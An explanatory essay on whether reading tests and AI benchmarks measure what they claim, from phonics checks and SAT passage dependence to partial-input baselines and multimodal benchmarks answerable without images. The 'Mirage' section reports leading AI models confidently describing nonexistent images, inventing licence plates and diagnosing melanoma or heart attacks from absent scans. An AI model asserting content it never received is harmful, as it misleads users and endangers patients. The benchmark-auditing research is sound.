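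### Words that no child has seen before

Testers can prevent this kind of guessing more directly by using nonwords, which are invented but pronounceable words such as "vap". A child cannot guess a nonword from its meaning or from the sentence around it, because it has neither, and she cannot remember it from an earlier book. To say it correctly, she has to turn the letters into sounds and blend them, perhaps with help from a familiar word such as "map". If the tester changes one letter and shows her "vop", her answer should change by one sound.

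Nonwords also expose guessing. A child who looks at the first letter or two and says the nearest word she knows will say a real word such as "van", which the tester will mark wrong. On a test of real words, the same habit would often produce the right answer. A fair scorer must still allow for accents, as Goodman insisted for real words, and accept more than one pronunciation where English spelling permits it.

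Landi and colleagues gave their first group, which had 23 children, nine made-up words (nonwords) and a standard test of real words. The two sets of scores shared about 69% of their variation, so the children who could read nonwords were mostly the ones who could read real words. This suggests that nonword tests measure a skill relevant to real reading, but the group was small and a correlation cannot show which skill leads to the other. Nonword tests also don't measure whether a child can read irregular words such as "yacht" or understand what she reads.

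### England's phonics screening check

Every state school in England gives a phonics screening check each year, in which children in year 1 (aged five or six) read 40 words aloud to a teacher. Half the words are real and half are invented. The teacher marks each word right or wrong, according to Tes, a British magazine for teachers. Each invented word has a picture of an imaginary creature beside it, so that children know not to try to match it to a real word. The picture doesn't help them pronounce the word, because a monster could as easily be called a "vap" as a "vop".

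The pass mark was 32 for many years, so a child could not pass on memory alone. Even if she recognised all 20 real words by sight, she still had to sound out at least 12 of the invented ones. The pass mark fell to 31 for the first time in 2026, according to HFL Education (2026), an English education company.

The Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment* reports that 82% of year 1 pupils met the standard in 2026, up from 80% the year before. Among disadvantaged pupils, 68% did. Lucas (2026), in *Phonics results return to pre-pandemic levels*, notes that the national figure was also 82% in 2019, and that 89% of pupils now meet the standard by the end of year 2. The government wants 90% to meet it. The pass mark was lowered by one in 2026, so part of the two-point rise came from the lower mark unless the words were harder than usual and the change kept the standard the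 same.

Children gain little from guessing on the check, but their scores still depend on the adult who marks it. In 2012 and 2013, schools knew in advance that the pass mark was 32. Nationally, far more children scored exactly 32 than 31, although the numbers should change only gradually from one mark to the next. Some teachers had probably given a child on 31 the benefit of the doubt on an unclear answer. They need not have been dishonest, since a five-year-old's answer can be hard to hear and a teacher who knows the child will naturally want her to pass.

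The government has since withheld the pass mark until after the check. The *2026 phonics screening check assessment and reporting arrangements* schedule the check for the week of 8 June and the announcement of the mark for 22 June. But the mark had been 32 so often that any teacher could have guessed it before 2026. Removing the temptation completely would require someone other than the teacher to mark the answers, perhaps from recordings.

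A single pass mark also hides how widely children's scores vary. In 2024, FFT Education Datalab, which analyses English school data, found that the most common score was full marks. To reach the 90% target, schools would need to bring the next 10% of children up to the pass mark, and those children scored between 14 and 31. A child who scored 14 still has a lot more to learn about letters and sounds than one who scored 31 and may have made just one careless slip.

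Many teachers complain that the check tests decoding and not reading. They are right about what it tests, so a pass doesn't prove that a child can read well. A child could pronounce every word in a paragraph about the tides without understanding it. Frank Vellutino, a psychologist who introduced Nicholson's study in the journal that published it, told Rothman that without care "you can make children good decoders, but poor readers". He defended teaching both letters and meaning.

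Goodman thought remedial classes were full of what teachers call "word callers", children who can read words aloud but don't understand them. Stanovich found little evidence for this. To show that a child is a word caller, a tester would have to check that she understands the same passage when someone reads it to her, and that she decodes it quickly as well as accurately. Otherwise, her trouble may be a limited vocabulary, or decoding so slow that she forgets the start of a sentence before she reaches the end. The phonics check can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure speed or understanding. A school needs separate tests for both, and a low score on either will be easier to interpret if the school already knows the child can decode.

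### What defenders of cueing can still argue

The experiments show that skilled readers do not rely on prediction to identify words, but they do not directly show what happens when a teacher tells a child to look at the picture or think about what would make sense. Geiger argues against this method in *Debunking Three-Cueing*, but grants that no single study has debunked it. She considers such a study a waste of money because she thinks the existing evidence is strong enough. Two studies published alongside Nicholson's did look at teaching. Rothman reports that both found direct instruction in sounds and letters helped children recognise words, though Vellutino pointed out that many of the children still could not read many words afterwards.

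A proper trial would compare similar classes that differed only in whether teachers used cueing prompts. Researchers would first have to decide which prompts count as cueing. Mora Modules' *Science As Metaphor* reasonably objects that critics call cueing ineffective without defining it as a teaching method. "Look at the picture" invites a child to skip the letters, but "Does that make sense?", asked after she has sounded out a word, may help her notice a mistake. Both are cueing in a loose sense, but the experiments give a much stronger reason to avoid the first.

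Others say the critics are attacking a simplified version of the theory. Reading Recovery's *The Stories We Tell Ourselves* suggests that the three-part scheme may have begun as a way to make Clay's more complex account easier for new teachers. The debate also continues in academic journals. In July 2026, *Reading & Writing Quarterly* published a review of three-cueing by Nicholas and Bradbury. Mora's *Cues, Cueing and Miscues* gives its subtitle as "Correcting a misunderstanding about the reading process".

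### Why schools changed so late

By 1986 Stanovich could cite more than a dozen studies in which poor readers used context at least as much as good readers did. Yet according to Spelfabet's *Multi-cueing*, the reading researcher Marilyn Adams found three-cueing so widespread in schools in the 1990s that she tried to trace its origin.

Part of the explanation is that teachers could see context working. *Context Cues in Reading* (Nicholson, Bailey and McArthur, 1991) describes a popular view among teachers that children read words better in context, and many children do. Goodman told Rothman that teachers were not relying on his 1965 paper: "They are relying on what their kids are doing now." But neither watching a child read a page nor keeping a running record shows a teacher which words the child would have missed on a list or will have forgotten a week later.

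The theory was also part of teacher training and of the books schools bought. NIFDI, an American institute that promotes direct instruction, described three-cueing in an article as an established part of most teacher training. Hanford reports that American school districts spend hundreds of millions of dollars on materials that include it. A teacher who doubted the theory would have had to set aside her training, her school's books and her colleagues' advice because of psychology papers she had probably never seen.

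In England, the national government could change the advice to every school at once. In 2006 guidance quoted by NIFDI, it warned that cues other than letters might produce "intelligent guesses" but were not reliable enough, and it told schools to make phonics the main way of reading unfamiliar words. It introduced the phonics check in 2012. American schools answer mainly to states and local districts, so change there came later and less evenly, after journalists and parents had taken up the subject. KRDO's *Nearly 1 in 3 teachers still use ‘discredited’ reading methods* (August 2026) reported that about a third of teachers still used such methods.

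Several states, including Ohio, have banned three-cueing, and Congress has considered using federal funding to support the change. In September 2026, the House passed a bipartisan bill to make evidence-based reading instruction a priority in some federal literacy grants (Schwartz, 2026, *Federal 'Science of Reading' Legislation Passes the House*). According to Johnson (2026) in *Ask the U.S. Senate to Halt Federal “Science of Reading” Mandates*, a broader Senate bill would make federal literacy funding depend on "alignment with the science of reading". Johnson opposes both bills and argues that a changing body of research cannot serve as a legal standard. The Senate had not announced a vote when he wrote on 21 September.

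The wording of a ban on three-cueing matters because teachers need context for purposes other than identifying words. Shanahan on Literacy's *Three-Cueing and the Law* warns that Ohio's ban could cover any teaching that draws on "meaning, structure and syntax", which would include most teaching of comprehension. It could even hinder good phonics lessons, because turning letters into sounds is only the first step in decoding. Stanovich had warned in 1986 against confusing the use of context to identify a word with its use to understand a sentence. Skilled readers rely on context to identify words less than Goodman believed, but they use it a great deal to understand sentences.

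## Comprehension questions answered without the passage

Schools and clinics test understanding by having someone read a passage and answer questions about it. Testers assume that the answers come from the passage. They can easily check this by asking the questions without showing the passage and comparing the score with what random guessing would produce. Psychologists have done this with people since at least the early 1970s, and computer scientists later did the same with machines.

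### A reading test that needed little reading

The Gray Oral Reading Test is one of the most widely used reading tests in the United States. In its third edition, a child read a passage of 80 to 150 words aloud, and the examiner then read out multiple-choice questions about it. In 2006 the psychologists Janice Keenan and Rebecca Betjemann gave people the questions without the passages. People did better than chance on 56 of the 65 questions, and on about 16 of them more than three-quarters of the answers were right. To take an invented example, it is easy to guess the answer to "Why did the girl take her umbrella?" if one of the options mentions rain.

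Children with a reading disability did as well as other children on the questions that needed no passage, but worse on the ones that did. Only nine of the 65 questions could reveal their difficulty. Suppose a typical child gets 80% of all the questions right, and a child with a reading disability gets 40% of those nine right and 80% of the other 56. Their totals are 52 and about 48. Few examiners would guess from a gap of four marks that the second child got only half as many of the questions that require reading right.

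*Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess* (Keenan, Betjemann and Olson, 2008) compared the Gray test with other comprehension tests in 510 young people aged 8 to 18. After allowing for how well each child understood spoken language, skill at reading single words explained a further 7.5% of the variation in Gray scores, against 34% on the Peabody test. The paper also notes that in the 2006 study, how easy a question was to answer without the passage best predicted whether people who had read the passage got it right. Those people may still have used the passages, since some questions are easy either way. But Keenan and colleagues warn that a child who decodes badly and understands little could look like a good comprehender on the Gray test.

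The Peabody test has the opposite problem. It depends on the text but measures decoding more than comprehension. The child reads one sentence, the examiner takes it away, and the child chooses the picture that matches it. Keenan and colleagues give a sentence of the same type, "The patients were amazed by the giraffe in the lobby". The four pictures show patients or parents, amazed by a giraffe or by graffiti. A child would have little basis for choosing without the sentence, but choosing the right picture mainly requires reading "patients" and "giraffe" correctly.

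The Gray test has since changed. According to PAR's *Gray Oral Reading Tests, Fifth Edition*, the publisher's page for the current version, children now answer in their own words, and this open-ended format "ensures that the items are passage-dependent". The format alone can't ensure that, because although it removes any clue in the options, a child can still say "because it was raining" without having read about the girl. Checking this requires trying the new questions on people who haven't seen the passages. PAR does report that the questions were completely revised and that studies show they depend on the passages.

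### College students and the missing passage

The Nelson-Denny Reading Test, for older students and adults, has 38 questions with five options each, so blind guessing earns 20%. In 2010 Coleman and colleagues gave the questions without the passages to 253 typical college students, who got 44 to 47% right. Another 26 students, at risk of a learning disability or attention disorder, got 41%. Both groups did better on science questions than on humanities questions, perhaps because general knowledge covers more of the science.

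When 115 other undergraduates tried the questions without passages, those with very strong verbal skills got 47 to 50% right, and those with average or weaker verbal skills got 34 to 37%. Students with a diagnosed learning disability did about as well as the rest. Institutions have used the Nelson-Denny to decide who needs extra time in exams, including the American law school admission test. A well-informed applicant with a reading disability might guess enough answers to score in the normal range and lose the extra time.

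The longest dispute was over the SAT, the American college admission test. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) found in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* that college students scored well above chance on the test's reading questions without seeing the passages. Students who did best without the passages tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading score depended substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

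Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin, however, argued in 1994 that although students can often answer without the passage, they are unlikely to do so in the exam, when it is in front of them. Sorrells and Britton summarise the argument in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*. Freedle and Kostin had tried to predict how hard each question was from features of the passage, features of the question, and overlaps between them, such as shared words. Eight features were useful, and seven of those involved the passage. If students had been answering from the options alone, the passage should have made little difference.

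Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked verbally able students how they had answered the questions without the passages. The students most often said they had chosen answers consistent with the other questions, or had worked out the missing passage's theme from the whole set of questions. These strategies also worked best. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, also studied how some questions about a passage help people guess the answers to others. Reconstructing a passage from the questions takes real verbal skill, which may be why good guessers also had high verbal scores. But it is a different skill from understanding a passage on the page, and a test writer can make it less useful by asking fewer questions about each passage.

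Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that the 350 students in the Powers and Wilson study scored above chance without the passages, but below 10,000 others who had them. The gap on individual questions was at most 21 percentage points. This seemingly small gap probably understates how much the passages helped, because the 350 students were verbally able and might have outscored the others if they had had the passages too. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* still found more than 60% of the revised SAT's reading questions flawed.

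### The same check on machines

In 2018 two groups of computer scientists applied the check to natural language inference, a task in which a model sees two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first is "A man is playing a guitar in the street", then "A man is making music" follows and "The man is not outdoors" is a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues trained models on the second sentence alone, and such models can still do well. Paid workers had written many of the sentences, and *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) explains that workers may use stock words such as "not" when they write a wrong answer. A model that has learned this habit can often answer correctly without seeing the first sentence.

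A partial-input baseline is the score a model gets when part of each item is withheld. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the idea to reading benchmarks, including by giving models the passage without the question. In *STARC*, Berzak and Malmaud (2020) found that, without seeing the passage, machines could guess the answers to 47% of the questions in RACE, a standard multiple-choice reading benchmark. In their own benchmark, they tied the answer options to specific parts of the text so that they could delete a part and test whether the question that relied on it became harder.

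Machine guesses can also help people who write tests for students. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, found that when a model can answer a question without the passage, people often can too. They use the model to estimate how many options remain plausible without the passage. The writer of a four-option question wants an estimate near four, because an estimate near one means that general knowledge is enough to answer it. A test writer could screen every draft question this way before trying it on students.

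### Choosing an answer without the question

Many benchmarks for language models have no passage, only a question and some options, so the equivalent check is to hide the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four openly available models and three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer letter would have. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 got 58.5% right, 33 percentage points above that baseline.

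An invented item shows how this is possible. The question is missing, and the options are:

- (A) It always stays the same distance from the Sun.
- (B) It never turns on its axis.
- (C) As it orbits the Earth, we see more or less of the half that the Sun lights up.
- (D) It does not reflect light.

The words "always", "never" and "not" make three of the options look suspicious. Option C is also by far the longest, because the writer took care to make it accurate. Someone who knows some astronomy can also work out that "it" is the Moon, that C is the only true statement, and that the question was probably why the Moon seems to change shape.

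A writer could shorten C and replace the other options with equally plain statements, such as "The Earth's shadow covers part of it" and "Clouds hide part of it". That would remove the clues in the wording, but a reader who knows about the Moon could still guess the question and its answer, so the item would still be flawed as a test of reading.

To find out how the models did it, Balepur and colleagues tested whether they remembered the answers from seeing the benchmarks in training. The researchers gave the models each question but printed the correct answer beside all four letters, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Across this and two similar tests, the models beat the baseline only once, and barely.

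Next, they showed the models each option separately and asked whether it was correct. To compare these answers with a choice among four, they gave 1/*n* of a mark when a model accepted *n* options including the right one, nothing when it accepted only wrong ones, and a quarter of a mark when it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they were given all four options together. The models must therefore have compared the options as well as reacting to suspicious words. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out only when the options appear together.

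Finally, the researchers had the models guess the missing question and then answer it, much as the SAT students had reconstructed the missing passage. This worked about as well as choosing an answer directly. The researchers then examined 43 ARC items that LLaMA-2 had answered correctly after guessing a question that one of the options did answer. In 42% of them, the guessed question meant the same as the original. So some of the success came from inferring the question, which is more sophisticated than spotting the word "not", though Balepur and colleagues say that such inference can't explain all of the success.

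These models had seen only a few examples of the task. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for clues more thoroughly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Score from options alone | Share settled by clues, if the rest were blind guesses |
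|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

The last column removes the marks that blind guessing would add. On MMLU, for instance, if clues give away the answers to 19 questions in 100, blind guessing on the other 81 adds about 20 correct answers, for a total of 39. In practice, clues more often improve the odds of a correct guess than give away the answer, so the column is only a rough guide.

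Most of these benchmarks were attempts to improve on older ones. People found they could often answer TruthfulQA questions by picking the odd one out of four options, so its makers cut the options to two. MMLU-Pro increased the options from four to ten. This lowered the score expected from random guessing, but a language model wrote the additional wrong options, and the clues to the right answer seem to have become stronger. HellaSwag has a similar weakness, because people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones.

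### What a partial-input score proves

Test takers who can score well without the evidence may still use it when they have it. The SAT's defenders argued this about students, and in 2022 Srikanth and Rudinger made the same point about language models.

If a model scores 39% from the options alone and 90% with the question added, the question must have made the difference on at least 51 items in 100. On the others, the model may have used the question, clues in the options, or both. To find out, a tester can keep the options and change the question. For the Moon item, the new question might be "Which of these would be true if the Moon were perfectly black?" A model that still answers C is probably relying on the options, while one that switches to D has taken account of the question.

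A low score is harder to interpret, because the guesser may have been too weak to find the clues. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 23% without special training and 41% with it. Other researchers had selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, to reduce such problems, and models without special training do score lower on it when given only the options. Yet the trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

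Even the best partial-input baseline would miss clues that appear only when the parts of an item are combined. Suppose the right option is always the one that repeats a word from the question. A baseline given only the question or only the options would score at chance, but a program that matched words between them would get full marks without understanding any. Feng and colleagues warned in 2019 that a partial-input baseline's failure does not prove a benchmark is free of such patterns.

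Balepur and colleagues recommend more robust designs, such as writing questions in pairs. One pair could be "The bottle did not fit in the box because it was too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". For each sentence, the test taker chooses whether "it" means the bottle or the box, and the two correct answers are opposite. Anyone who sees only the options and picks the same one both times gets one of the two right, which is the chance level. The pair can still contain a clue of the kind Feng and colleagues had in mind. If every pair followed this pattern, a program could answer correctly without knowing anything about boxes, by learning that "big" means the first object and "small" the second.

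### Answering without the options

Removing the options removes every clue they contain, but it makes marking harder. A simple program can check a letter, but a correct answer to the Moon question could be worded in many ways. Chandak and colleagues propose what they call answer matching. The model being tested answers the question in its own words, without seeing any options. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer, so it doesn't have to be able to judge the answer unaided.

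To test the method, they used a mathematics benchmark on which a program can mark free answers exactly. They measured how well each way of marking agreed with the program using Scott's π, which is

π = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

where *P*o is the share of answers on which two markers agree and *P*e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

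| Way of marking | Agreement with exact marking (π) |
|---|---|
| Large model (DeepSeek v3) compares answer with reference | 0.98 |
| Very small model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) compares answer with reference | 0.97 |
| Large model judges answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Model being tested accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the errors in the multiple-choice marking, the model got credit for a question it could not answer in its own words. For MMLU-Pro and for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the researchers checked the matching method against human markers instead. The better of the matching models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

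Without answer options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model reached only 60%. The models' ranking also changed, so the options had helped some models more than others. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when given options.

The method doesn't suit every question, since one like "Which of the following is a metal?" has dozens of correct answers without the answer options. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of the questions for such reasons, which left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. They also did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

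In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) made the same change to 1,365 questions about MRI scanner physics and operation, and tested models that were current in early 2026. The last column below adds the marks each model would have gained by guessing at random among four options whenever its free answer was wrong.

| Model | With options | Without options | Without options, plus blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
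| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.6% | 61.1% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.2% | 58.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 37.1% | 52.8% |

Llama was 3.4 points behind Opus with the answer options and 24 points behind without them. Blind guessing explains about ten points of the drop for the three stronger models and 16 for Llama, leaving at least 26 points unexplained for each model.

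Clues in the options probably account for some of this gap. In 85% of the questions, the right option was more than 1.3 times as long as the average wrong one. Strict marking also explains some of it. Radau checked the marking model's verdicts on 136 of Sonnet's answers and disagreed with 14, of which 13 were too harsh. If that held for the whole test, Sonnet's score without options would rise by about nine points, to 67%. Blind guesses on the remaining questions would then raise it to about 75%, still 20 points below its score with options.

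Options can also help legitimately, by showing what kind of answer is needed or by helping a model recall something it has only partly learned. In a further test, Radau suggested a wrong answer to each model and asked whether it agreed. The suggestion was always false, yet every model's accuracy rose. Recognising a right answer requires some knowledge, so a model's score without options may understate its knowledge, even though its score with options overstates what it can recall.

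Which score matters more depends on how people will use the model. On questions about operating one manufacturer's scanners, the models scored 88 to 95% with answer options and 14 to 30% without them. The score without options matters more for a technician who asks a chatbot for a scanner setting, because the technician will not usually have four options to give it.

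## Image questions answered without the image

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, and researchers test them by asking questions about pictures. The first large sets of such questions appeared in the mid-2010s. The writers were looking at the pictures, so they mostly asked about things that were there. "Yes" was therefore usually the right answer to questions that began "Do you see a", and "tennis" was often right when a question asked what sport someone was playing.

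In 2017 Yash Goyal and colleagues revised the best-known set of image questions by pairing each question with two similar pictures that call for different answers. A program that ignores the pictures will give the same answer for a tennis match and a baseball game, so it will get at most one right. Many newer benchmarks lack this protection because they attach only one picture, or one set of pictures, to each question.

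### Describing pictures that nobody sent

For *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images. They wrote ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds and licence plates. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" A sensible reply would be that there is no X-ray. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. If a reply did neither, the researchers counted it as a "mirage", their word for a confident description of an image that does not exist. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models tested all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

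Some replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, "BYR 3342", and put the number of people in a crowd at exactly 98. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the features that supposedly identified the tissue.

The mirage rate depends on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. In the companies' own chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question made mirages more common again. These additions imply that an image is present, so the highest rates partly reflect misleading prompts. But a failed upload could mislead a model in the same way if the surrounding software still reports an attached file.

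This could be dangerous in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, with the false attachment note in place. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common replies, but replies naming a disease outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

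### How much of the score survives

The 200 questions had no right answers, so they could only show that models fail to abstain. To find out how often models can be right without the image, the researchers ran four models on six existing benchmarks with the images or video removed. Most of the prompts told the model to choose exactly one option, so abstaining would have meant disobeying. The models kept 70 to 80% of their original accuracy on average, and 60 to 99% on individual benchmarks.

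These percentages include the marks that anyone would get by guessing. VQA-RAD, one of the six, has 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model scored 70% with the scans and then tossed a coin without them, it would score about 50% and seem to have kept 71% of its accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level *c* from both scores:

share kept above chance = (score without images − *c*) / (score with images − *c*)

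Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 from medical exams, and MMMU-Pro has 1,730 from 30 college subjects.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 44% | 62% | 71% | 55% |
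| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 64% | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 44% | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 66% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 78% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 68% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 81% | 55% | 35% |

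The models scored well above chance without images in every row of the table, though the last column is much lower than the headline figure. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and gained 37 points with them, which conflicts with the paper's claim that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. The table and the claim may be based on separate runs.

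Other benchmarks depend on the image much more. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight smaller models that anyone can download on nine benchmarks. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, the models averaged 46.5% with images and 42.7% without. Without images, their average scores fell from 78.6% to 9.5% on CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a photo, and from 73.5% to 1.6% on RefCOCO, which asks for a description of a marked part of a photo. A medical exam question usually includes a case history that narrows down the diagnosis, but a question like "How many headsets are there in the image?" gives no clue to the number.

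### Where the right answers come from

Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) knew about this problem and tried hard to prevent it in *MicroVQA*. Biologists wrote the questions with full answers, and a language model turned them into multiple choice. In the first version, GPT-4o scored 85.1% with the images and 82.7% without them. The right option was typically about twice as long as a wrong one.

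Burgess and colleagues then built a program to remove the clues. One model answers a question without the image and explains how it did so. Another rewrites the question and the wrong options to block that strategy, and the cycle repeats until the first model fails. One question asked what had caused "eye-ball" shaped features in an electron microscope image. GPT-4o correctly chose ice contamination, partly because ice can form circular shapes. The rewritten question called the features "spherical" and offered air bubbles as an alternative. Rewriting the questions lowered GPT-4o's score with images from about 80% to 47%. Burgess and colleagues warned that later models might find new clues. Newer models scored 32 to 45% without images, compared with 22% for random guessing, which suggests that they did.

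To see how far such clues could take a model, Asadi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model. It has three billion parameters (the adjustable settings inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions that were not in its training data, it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the model could hardly have memorised the benchmark beforehand.

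The result shows that a model can get a high score on ReXVQA without looking at an X-ray. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, so it could learn which answers usually went with which wording. Its score doesn't mean that it knows more about chest X-rays than a radiologist does. A hospital that chose software by this score could end up with a program that ignores its patients' scans.

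Models also seem to use some clues only when nobody mentions that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to make its best guess and explain it. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two. If the instruction made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand times. The researchers think the model becomes more cautious when told to guess, and otherwise uses patterns that it would not use under that instruction. They tested only one model this way, and the request for an explanation may also have affected its answers.

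The finding matters to benchmark makers because many of them look for clues by telling a model that it won't get the image. Burgess and colleagues did this and may have missed some clues as a result. Asadi and colleagues also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA are public, so the model may have learned their patterns, or some of their answers, in training.

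### One kind of mirage or two

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that models produce mirages in two ways. Sometimes the model gets the answer from the wording of the question alone. At other times, they suggest, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that.

They looked for signs of this in the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) of two open models. They wanted to study answers that ignore an image even when the model has one, but nobody can identify these from the answer alone. So they called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage if the model without the image said that it could not tell. They reworded each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image where one wording led to a mirage-like answer and the other did not. Finally,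 they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell the two kinds of answer apart from the activations.

Guessing would be right half the time on the balanced test. The basic probe was right 57 to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, so the activations carry some information about the difference. A probe that compared the activations with and without the image was right 71 to 97% of the time. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the labels depend on what the model said without the image, and this probe could use activations from that run. The labels are also rough, since a model may guess "no pneumonia" without an X-ray, then examine the X-ray and correctly give the same answer.

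The case for two mechanisms rests mainly on VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best. On MMMU-Pro, the smaller model was typically about 3.3 times as confident in the right answer when given the question as when given only "What is the answer?" On VQA-RAD, the question made it about a third less confident. Because the wording of VQA-RAD questions therefore gives the model little help, Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that it relies on imagined images, though they call this a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by changing the suspect activations and checking whether the answers change. If there are two mechanisms, rewriting the questions will address only the one that depends on wording.

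### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark:

1. Give every model the whole benchmark without images, and record which questions each gets right.
2. Remove every question that at least one model got right.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
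4. Test all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, without the optional third step. It removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro. Scores on the remaining questions were mostly much lower. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro.

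The researchers call the removed questions "compromised", but a model can also get a question right by luck. Suppose three models guess blindly and independently on a question with four options. Each is wrong with probability 3/4, so all three are wrong with probability (3/4)³, or 42%. B-Clean would then remove the other 58% of questions, even if none of them contained a single clue. With *n* models and *k* options, the share it removes by luck alone is

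1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*

which gives 49% for three models and five options. The share grows with every model in the comparison. Ten blind guessers would remove 94% of a four-option benchmark.

The number of options therefore matters. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives five for the questions with images. MicroVQA has some questions with four options and some with five, and its chance level of 22% implies that about 40% have four. Correcting for luck at that level would remove about 52% of the score without images. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) increased the options from four to ten to make guessing harder and kept a four-option version only for comparison, but Asadi and colleagues describe the questions they used as having four. With ten, the correction would have removed only 27%.

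All three models scored above chance without images, so they were not guessing blindly. Comparing which questions they got right is a better way to detect luck. Three strong models should usually all answer a question correctly if its wording gives away the answer, but if they are mostly guessing, their correct answers will be scattered across different questions, and B-Clean will remove far more questions than any one model answered correctly.

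| Benchmark | Removed if all three guess blindly | Removed if all are right on the same questions | Removed if their right answers are unrelated | Actually removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 52% | 45% | 79% | 77% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 49% | 49% | 82% | 74% |
| MMMU-Pro | 58% | 50% | 85% | 75% |

The third and fourth columns use each model's actual score without images. On MicroVQA, the models' right answers overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. Many of these answers were probably lucky guesses, perhaps after a model had ruled out an option or two, though the models may also have noticed different clues. On the other two benchmarks the models agreed more often, which suggests that more of those questions contain clues that any strong model can find.

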